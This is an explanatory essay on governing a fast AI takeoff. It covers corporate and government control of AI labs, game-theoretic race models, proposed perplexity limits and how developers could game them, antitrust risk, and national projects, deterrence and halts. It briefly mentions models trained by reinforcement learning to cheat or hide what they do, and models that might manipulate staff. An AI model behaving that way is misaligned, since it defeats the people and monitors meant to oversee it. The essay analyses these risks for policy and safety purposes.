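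Before the filing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees side with them. So the employees might decide a conflict between trustees and founders. That is a real check in ordinary times, but in a takeoff most employees might not know what the dispute was about, and fewer people would have a vote if AI had replaced many of them.

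Share classes determine only legal control. Anthropic addresses Claude's loyalty separately, in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also gives the company's official decision-making processes, rather than any individual, the final say on oversight of the model. If training reliably produced this behaviour, a chief executive who defied the board would lose the model's help. Nobody can yet be sure that it does, and a version without safeguards might help the executive anyway.

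### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them, although it received only about a quarter of the shares. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, under conditions the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general.

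On paper this is a stronger power than Anthropic's trustees have, because the committee can intervene in a particular decision without replacing a director. But a power to halt a release does not clearly cover a model that the company only uses internally. The foundation and the company also started with almost the same directors, so most of the board's supervisors were supervising themselves. And like the old board in 2023, the foundation has a legal right to dismiss executives, which is of little use if the people or systems that run the company won't cooperate.

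### When the government wants command

Governments can act faster than either company's overseers. In June 2026, a US export control directive led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government hadn't given it specific details of the security concern. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that the company also called the order disproportionate. Anthropic still complied, which supports MacAskill's view that a company is in a weak position against its own government. However, the order only restricted who could use the models and didn't let officials decide what the models would do.

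The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about whether the company could restrict the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

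The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, because a supplier that can retrain a model can change how an army's systems behave, and a hidden loyalty would work the same way. It is also hard to see why a private company, whose founders answer to almost nobody, should decide what an elected government's armed forces may do.

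But the limits Anthropic wanted would also have been a check on a coup. A leader who wants to use AI against his own citizens needs systems that will spy on them and weapons that will fire without a soldier's consent. If the government accepts only models that never refuse, it gives up the protection that soldiers have provided in the past by disobeying orders. Punishing a company for asking for limits will also make other companies slower to request them.

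Congress could settle the matter better than either side, by writing limits on military AI into law and requiring every supplier to train its models to respect them. Neither a company nor a president could then change the limits alone. Drafting and passing such a law would take many months, as would retraining and testing the models, so Congress would have to start well before a takeoff.

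## Agreements between rival developers

Without waiting for Congress, rival developers could agree to take the same precautions so that none of them falls behind by being careful. Whether such a deal would hold depends on what a developer could gain by skipping them, and game theorists have modeled this.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams are trying to build the first AGI, and the model describes them with four quantities:

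- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu).
- **Safety (s)** is how much care the team chooses to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full precautions).
- **Score** is c − s. The team with the highest score builds AGI first.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it is just as happy for a rival to win. At 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

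The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4. B can then cut its own safety to 0.19, score 0.41 and win. B's AI would cause a disaster 81% of the time, but B prefers those odds to losing. To be sure of winning, A must match the 0.6 that B would score with no precautions, so A cuts its safety to 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

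Now suppose enmity is 0.5 and A chooses a safety level of 0.6. Letting A win is then worth 0.3 to B. To win, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and victory would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. B therefore doesn't try, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 0.3 therefore takes full precautions if enmity is 0.3 or less.

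More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. With two teams the average gap is a third of the range of capabilities, and with five teams it is a sixth. If μ is 1, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
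| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that information raises the danger. The table supports this if the alternative is complete ignorance. A team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up, but a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would matter.

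Complete ignorance isn't realistic, though, because developers know roughly how good their own systems are. In the model, whether it is safer for them to know about each other's systems too depends on how widely capabilities vary. With enmity at 0.5, the race is safer when teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own. If capabilities vary three times as widely, it is safer when each team knows only its own. For two teams, the chance of disaster is then 8%, compared with 16% when each also knows the other's capability.

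Knowing each other's capabilities raises the leader's safety level in a lopsided race and lowers it in a close one. For example, suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader has a capability of 0.9. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45 whatever its rival's capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can choose 0.8 against a rival with a capability of 0.1, but only 0.1 against a rival with 0.8.

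A later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager drops the assumption that the best score always wins. A better score only improves a team's chances, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. Suppose two equal teams both have a safety level of 0.8, and enmity is 1. Each has an even chance of winning, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.4. In a very decisive race, cutting safety to 0.7 might raise a team's chance of winning to 90% and its expected payoff to 0.63, so the team will make the cut. In a less decisive race, the same cut might raise the chance to only 52%, which lowers the expected payoff to 0.36, so the team is better off keeping its safety at 0.8.

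They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that information about rivals' capabilities discourages weak teams from racing hard but encourages evenly matched ones to race harder. So there is no general rule that developers should hide their capabilities from one another.

Being first in AI is not a very decisive advantage at the moment, because the company in second place still earns billions. A fast takeoff would make it more decisive, since a few months' lead could become an enormous gap in capability. The leading developers are also close together, and publishing test scores is most likely to do harm when a race is both close and decisive.

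Both models leave out a lot. In both, each team chooses its safety level once, nobody can punish a rival for carelessness, and every team knows how dangerous it is to cut corners. A real developer may cut corners because it doesn't believe in the danger, and lower enmity wouldn't help with that.

A deal may be possible when both the winner and the loser would gain from it, as in the first model's example with enmity at 0.5. There, the race is worth 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B. If both could bind themselves to full precautions, A would still win, but the race would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B.

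When enmity is 1, B gains nothing from a deal once it knows it is behind. Bitter rivals should therefore make a binding deal before either knows who will lead. At that point, the deal gives each team an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5, compared with about 0.17 without one.

### What developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

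If the leading project believed this promise, it would have one fewer rival and could slow down. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it with safety as its stated purpose. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race, but the two companies went on competing. OpenAI could argue that AGI is more than two years away, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough, and nobody else has the authority to overrule it. A rival that hid its best system could also reach the point where the promise applies without OpenAI knowing.

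OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting further development if a model could fully automate AI research, until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment doesn't depend on OpenAI's opinion of other developers. One sign of such a model would be a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

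The same framework lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards in response to a careless rival if it first confirms that the risk has changed, publicly admits that it is making an adjustment, and judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, but this would still allow a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and the rival's rated 40, OpenAI could go down to 41.

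The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it sounds, because once one dangerous system is public, each further one seems to add little risk. The framework may not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it.

In July 2026, employees of rival companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. It acknowledges that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

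*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a letter that had 1,134 signatures on 28 July and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and senior people at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown, so endorsing it required very little of the companies, but it may still be useful. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". A developer will keep to a deal only if it thinks the others will, and that is easier to believe of people who have said publicly that they might need to slow down. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government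 got involved.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei ran the leading company.

The leader has the most to gain from freezing the race, but in the race model a binding deal also benefits the team that is behind, unless enmity is total. Amodei's self-interest therefore doesn't show that his proposal is bad for everyone else, though it is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the terms. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

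### A limit measured in perplexity

A deal to limit AI capability needs a way to measure that capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict very large amounts of data, and that the other methods mainly put this intelligence to use.

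Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning and other training to teach it to reason through problems, use tools and follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining alone.

Suppose a model reads a passage of four tokens and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/64, and its fourth root, about 0.354, is the typical probability the model gave to the right token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or about 2.83, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.04, and call it the loss. Better models have a lower loss.

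OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7), and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76 (roughly 2.1). Models gained expert-level skill at cyberattacks during this numerically small drop, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

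Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. At that level the typical probability is about 50%, so the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well on such models. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone, with further limits to follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down.

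Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

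A limit on perplexity has advantages over the usual alternative, a limit on computing power. More efficient pretraining weakens a computing limit but not a perplexity limit. A perplexity limit also works regardless of how much of the research is done by AI, which matters in a takeoff. A developer can measure loss before the later stages of training, so it can learn that a model will be too strong before finishing it.

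### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to work with other developers on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argued that a limit based on loss would need other rules beside it, because loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

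His best evidence comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capabilities index and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. If Anthropic's index uses roughly the same scale as Epoch's, on which the best models gain 16.6 points a year, the 15.5-point gap represents about eleven months of progress that a limit on loss would not have prevented.

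*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than GPT-4's, although it came out almost three years later. A limit on pretraining set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made by the end of 2025. Pretraining has since become important again, with a large fall in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit today would slow progress more than one in 2023 would have.

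In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly capability improves among models with the same loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models. By that measure, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75% of full speed). It would probably slow progress less than that, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Even so, making a six-month takeoff last a year would be very valuable.

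Kaplan warns that the shift to reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, which can include cheating or hiding what the model is doing. A limit on loss alone could therefore give developers a reason to make their models more capable through reinforcement learning, the method that is hardest to keep safe.

A developer could also easily game the measure by making its model's loss look worse than it is, to stay within the limit. For example, it could make the model give 10% of its probability to a nonsense token that never occurs. The probability of every real token would fall by a tenth, which would add 0.105 to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.68, inside the range that worries Pachocki, would then have a measured loss of about 0.785, worse than models that already exist. Its ranking of the real tokens wouldn't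 change, so it would be just as useful once the developer told it to ignore the nonsense token.

Two honest developers could also get different results for similar models, because each measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/8. If the word is one token, the loss per token is 2.08. If another developer splits it into three tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, the loss per token is 0.69, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much nearer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and it is if developers measure loss per character on the same text.

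A deeper objection is that a limit on finished models lets research continue. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers would keep accumulating better algorithms during the slowdown, and that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole them. He preferred limits on computing power. But developers can get around those with better algorithms, so a serious agreement would probably need both kinds of limit.

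Developers also can't predict from a model's loss which abilities it will have. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A limit at a loss of 0.70 might be far too strict or come too late, and developers would have to choose it before knowing which.

### What outside checks would add

Most of these problems are easier to solve if somebody other than the developer measures the models. Neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, but Kaplan's reply proposes placing evaluators inside the companies. An outside body could keep a secret collection of recent text, run every company's model on it and calculate the loss per character. An evaluator with access to the model itself would spot the nonsense token in minutes. It could also test what the model can do after reinforcement learning, which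 the loss doesn't measure.

Checks also reduce the reward for cheating. Suppose two evenly matched developers agree to stop for three months, and one secretly carries on. If nobody finds out, the cheater ends up three months ahead. If an evaluator notices after two weeks and the honest developer starts work again at once, the cheater gains only two weeks. If the takeoff has made research five times faster, two weeks still yields ten weeks of ordinary progress, so the evaluators would have to watch continuously rather than visit every quarter.

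An evaluator can also keep rivals from learning too much about each other. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. An evaluator could report only that a company was below the limit, not its score. Rivals would then know that the company was keeping its promise, but not how close behind it they were. In a close race, information about that gap is the most likely to make them cut corners.

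The evaluators would have to know about all of a company's computers, because the company could train a forbidden model in a data centre they had never seen. They also couldn't inspect a company that had not agreed to let them in. An agreement between American companies would not slow Chinese developers who are only months behind.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

To a customer, an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic not to build better models looks much like an agreement between two carmakers not to build better cars. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts may rule the deal illegal without looking closely at its effects. A company can be fined up to $100 million, an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

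Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 an American engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument, because the law assumes that competition is good and only Congress can make exceptions. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would claim to be acting in the public interest, but the case shows that an agreement to hold back a technology can be a cartel even if nobody has fixed a price. European law does allow exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers enough.

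The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They can usually share safety research or develop a common test without much trouble, but a joint limit on capability or a joint pause is far riskier. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which companies would "individually" adopt common limits, which is legally safer because a company is free to restrict itself. However, a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is harder to keep, because the company may lose the race. A promise to stop only if rivals also stop starts to look like an agreement.

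American companies can ask the government for rules together, as they did in *Pacing the Frontier*. They can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. An answer often takes months, though in 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer questions about the pandemic within seven days. A favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could give the companies full protection, by exempting such agreements or by making the limit compulsory.

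During a takeoff, a chief executive who thought the alternative was a catastrophe would probably agree to a pause and deal with the lawsuits later. Competition law may do more harm before the takeoff, when the danger still seems distant and a cautious lawyer can easily persuade the company not to discuss terms with its rivals. The companies would then have to negotiate a pause from scratch in the few weeks when they most needed one.

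## What governments could do: one project, deterrence or a halt

Companies can promise to slow down, but only governments can require them to, exempt such promises from competition law, and bargain with the governments of foreign developers. Governments have four main options. One government could merge its country's developers into a national project, or several governments could run a project together. States could threaten to sabotage any rival that seemed close to superintelligence. Or they could agree to stop or slow development and check that everyone was complying.

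| | Racing | Theft | Concentration of power | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Ends most of it at home, may speed it up abroad | Fewer systems to guard, but a bigger prize | Very high | Perhaps months, longer for good checks |
| International project | Ends it among members | Several countries each hold part of the weights | High, but several governments share it | Probably years |
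| Deterrence by sabotage | Slows it, if the threats are credible | Works only if foreign spies can get in | Low between states | None for the threat itself |
| Halt or verified slowdown | Stops or slows everyone who complies | Stolen ideas can help a secret project | Moderate, because somebody has to enforce it | One to two years for the monitoring technology alone |

### One national project

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress urged a programme like the Manhattan Project, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar asked whether such a project would be wise. They imagine the US government merging all the western developers, or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one project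 pretrains new models.

A merger would end most of the racing between American companies, though teams inside the single project might still compete. Regulation could end some of the racing without a merger. Rivalry also has some benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

Merging American AI companies could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose three equal companies merge. In the growth model with λ at 0.6, tripling the research input makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If China is six months behind and continues at the same pace, the American lead grows to about 17 months' worth of progress within a year. But if China merges its own developers at the same time, with the same effect, the gap stays at what used to be six months' worth of progress, which China can now cover in about three months.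 The Americans would then have about half as much time for a pause as before the merger.

Davidson and Hadshar add that a project founded to beat China would find it politically hard to stop for safety, even with a long lead. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

A single project would leave thieves fewer systems to attack, and it could have the best protection the government can provide. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project could have as many employees to bribe as several smaller ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect merging projects to do more against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger motive to attack a single project. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

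They worry most about power. A single project would have no western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Its customers would have no alternative, so the rest of the world might get worse AI, and get it later. It would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but a monopoly could change that policy whenever it liked, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell their best products to survive.

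They conclude that nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good. That guess depends partly on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of taking over. If a merger cut that risk by a fifth, the reduction would be less than two percentage points, which a greater danger of dictatorship could easily outweigh. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, the reduction would be ten points, and they might well accept the greater danger of dictatorship.

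One reader compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn of good and bad AIs. If attack is easier than defence, a bad AI does more harm than a good one can undo, so there should be as few projects as possible. If each project has an independent 10% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one of five projects builds one is 41%.

One author replied that a good project might also save the others. It could share a working alignment method, show by experiment that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power, or prove that a company can be safe and profitable. The reader estimated that, if each happened, a shared method would have a 75% chance of making a real difference, the experiments 30% and the profitable example 20%. The reader also doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors.

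The author said he would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. He is right only if the two can contain the other three. If any unaligned system can destroy the world, the five projects are certain to end in disaster, while the single project has a 40% chance of avoiding it.

He finally concluded that several projects are safer for the next few years, but that a single project could easily become the safer option once AI can design weapons that could end the world. This is a sensible compromise for a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the change might come within weeks, which is too little time to merge five companies.

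Some people think a merger of AI projects is inevitable and would start designing one now. They argue that training may become too expensive for more than one project, that the leader may pull so far ahead that nobody else matters, or that the government may insist on a merger for national security. Davidson and Hadshar answer that two companies can still afford to compete if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that governments often control contractors without merging them.

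One proposal for limiting the leader's head start is to make it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, so those models would be roughly a year behind. If software progress became ten times faster, they would be only about ten weeks behind, so the rule would automatically shorten the head start in a takeoff. But each sale would create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

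### Rules for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse lists seven features that would make a national project safer, but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. The features are reporting rules, pause procedures, a board with binding authority, independent audits, a division that tracks rivals and prepares for diplomatic crises, a team that develops ways to verify treaties, and limits on automated research.

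Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The instruction would go through a senior colleague on duty, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a disloyal employee could abuse this power, but notes that nobody has ruled out a takeoff within hours, which would leave no time to ask permission.

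Urgent warnings would reach the president through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

The board would vote before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal deployment, and whenever the model was about to receive new permissions. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it, so the project should expect to pause.

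A national project could keep to these rules more easily than a company, because no domestic rival could overtake it during a pause. But the rules do less to limit the power of whoever controls the project. A president could ignore the board or pressure its members, and there would be no competing company to turn to.

The president might be able to start the project quickly under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, although its reach is contested. Only Congress could give the board legal authority. A merger during a takeoff would therefore probably concentrate power months before any checks on it took effect, if they ever did.

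### One international project

A project run by several governments would have some of those checks built in, because each member would fear domination by the others. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a version based on the satellite organisation Intelsat and includes a draft treaty. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Others, including China and Taiwan, could join later.

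The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could invest without voting rights.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on its goals, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The founders together would hold 67% of the shares, just over two-thirds, so if one of the larger founders objected, the United States would need votes from non-founders.

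Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved the training and could check that the model would not be able to do much AI research by itself. The project could change this limit as algorithms improved.

A government that hosts half the data centres might ignore a vote, so Forethought adds physical safeguards. The other half of the project's computers would be in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights. Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than a running one, because the project has to decrypt a model to use it. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its computers. A milder version would let each founding country destroy only its own share of the chips.

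The United States might join to share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other founders could also press it to join by threatening to withhold what it needs, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought admits that such threats sound unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that a takeoff is close and that whoever is left out may lose all power.

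China is harder to persuade. If it stayed outside the project but kept to the training limit and did not attack members, it would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. That might be better than losing a race. But China would have to trust a project in which its main rival had more than half the votes and which would soon be too strong for anyone to punish.

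The note's author has become more hesitant about an international project since writing it, partly because a software-driven takeoff now seems likely to be milder. The case for such a project is therefore strongest if the takeoff is fast, when governments would have the least time to create one. Intelsat's members signed an interim agreement in 1964 but didn't agree on permanent terms until 1971. The draft treaty is also interim, which would save some time, but moving half the computers abroad would take years.

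### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on a project might still stop one another from building superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that they are already in a position to do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four main premises:

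1. If one state builds a superintelligence, every other state is in danger, whether the builder keeps control of it or not.
2. States that see this coming will act to prevent it.
3. They can disable an AI project fairly easily, and the project can't protect itself.
4. A state that knows all this will not make a bid for dominance in the first place.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project, then have an insider or a hacker quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Moving a data centre underground for protection could take three to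 five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The large advantages of deterrence over a merger or a treaty are that it needs no negotiation and keeps any one state from dominating the rest. But the argument for deterrence was easier to make for nuclear weapons, and a fast takeoff weakens most of its premises.

Rivals first have to notice the bid in time. Satellite photographs wouldn't reveal it, so rivals would have to rely on spies. The evidence would probably be ambiguous, since even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could only estimate the company's acceleration within a wide range.

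Suppose that a rival makes a real bid in one year out of twenty, and that spies raise the alarm in 90% of those years and in 5% of the others. Slightly more than half of all alarms would be false. A careful government would want to confirm an alarm before attacking anyone. If confirmation took two months and the project's research was running ten times faster than before, the project would have made 20 months of ordinary progress by then.

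Sabotage also has to cause more than a short delay. The standard example, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and continued. A spoiled training run would likewise delay the project by some weeks, and its engineers might fix the weakness that let the saboteurs in.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sabotage is easier to hide because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. But a project that blames its failure on a bug has no reason to feel deterred, and will try again. Tampering could also make the model more dangerous without making it weaker, since someone who corrupts training data can't be sure what the model will learn instead.

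Sabotage becomes harder as the takeoff continues. Today a project needs many thousands of chips in a few enormous buildings. If better software lets the project do the same work with a hundredth of the chips, it can spread them across many small sites, and its AI can help defend those sites.

In a related criticism, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, and that nobody can be sure either will remain possible. For deterrence to work, AI companies' security would have to stop terrorists from stealing the model weights but still be weak enough for foreign governments to get in. RAND's security level 5, which a project would need in a fast takeoff, is meant to keep those governments out. A country that improved its companies' security could therefore appear to be preparing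 a bid for dominance.

The last danger is escalation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation for it is ruinous, so leaders have strong reasons to wait. An attack on a data centre would be a preventive strike based on uncertain evidence, and leaders might expect it to have few consequences. The country attacked may have nuclear weapons and may believe it was only running a chatbot. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

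Hendrycks and colleagues foresee this objection. They want states to agree openly on how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres far from cities and develop better cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles. They also suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would let them avoid sabotaging ordinary commercial data centres.

These measures, especially inspections, would help a good deal. But rivals would have to negotiate most of them, so the safer form of deterrence would take much longer to set up than the crude form, which exists by default. If a takeoff began before rivals had agreed on these measures, each government would have to guess how the others would respond.

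### A halt or a verified slowdown

If rivals are going to inspect one another anyway, they could use the inspections to enforce an agreement. Barnett and Scher of MIRI want governments to build the "off switch" that MIRI now favours, and then to use it. They expect a halt to last until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which could take decades. They rate the risk as acceptable in only this one of their four scenarios. The other three are a US national project, deterrence and something close to present policy.

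Those ratings depend heavily on MIRI's view that superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. But the off switch should also appeal to people who don't share that view. A government that thinks a halt is unnecessary today may want one after a serious accident, when it would be too late to start counting chips.

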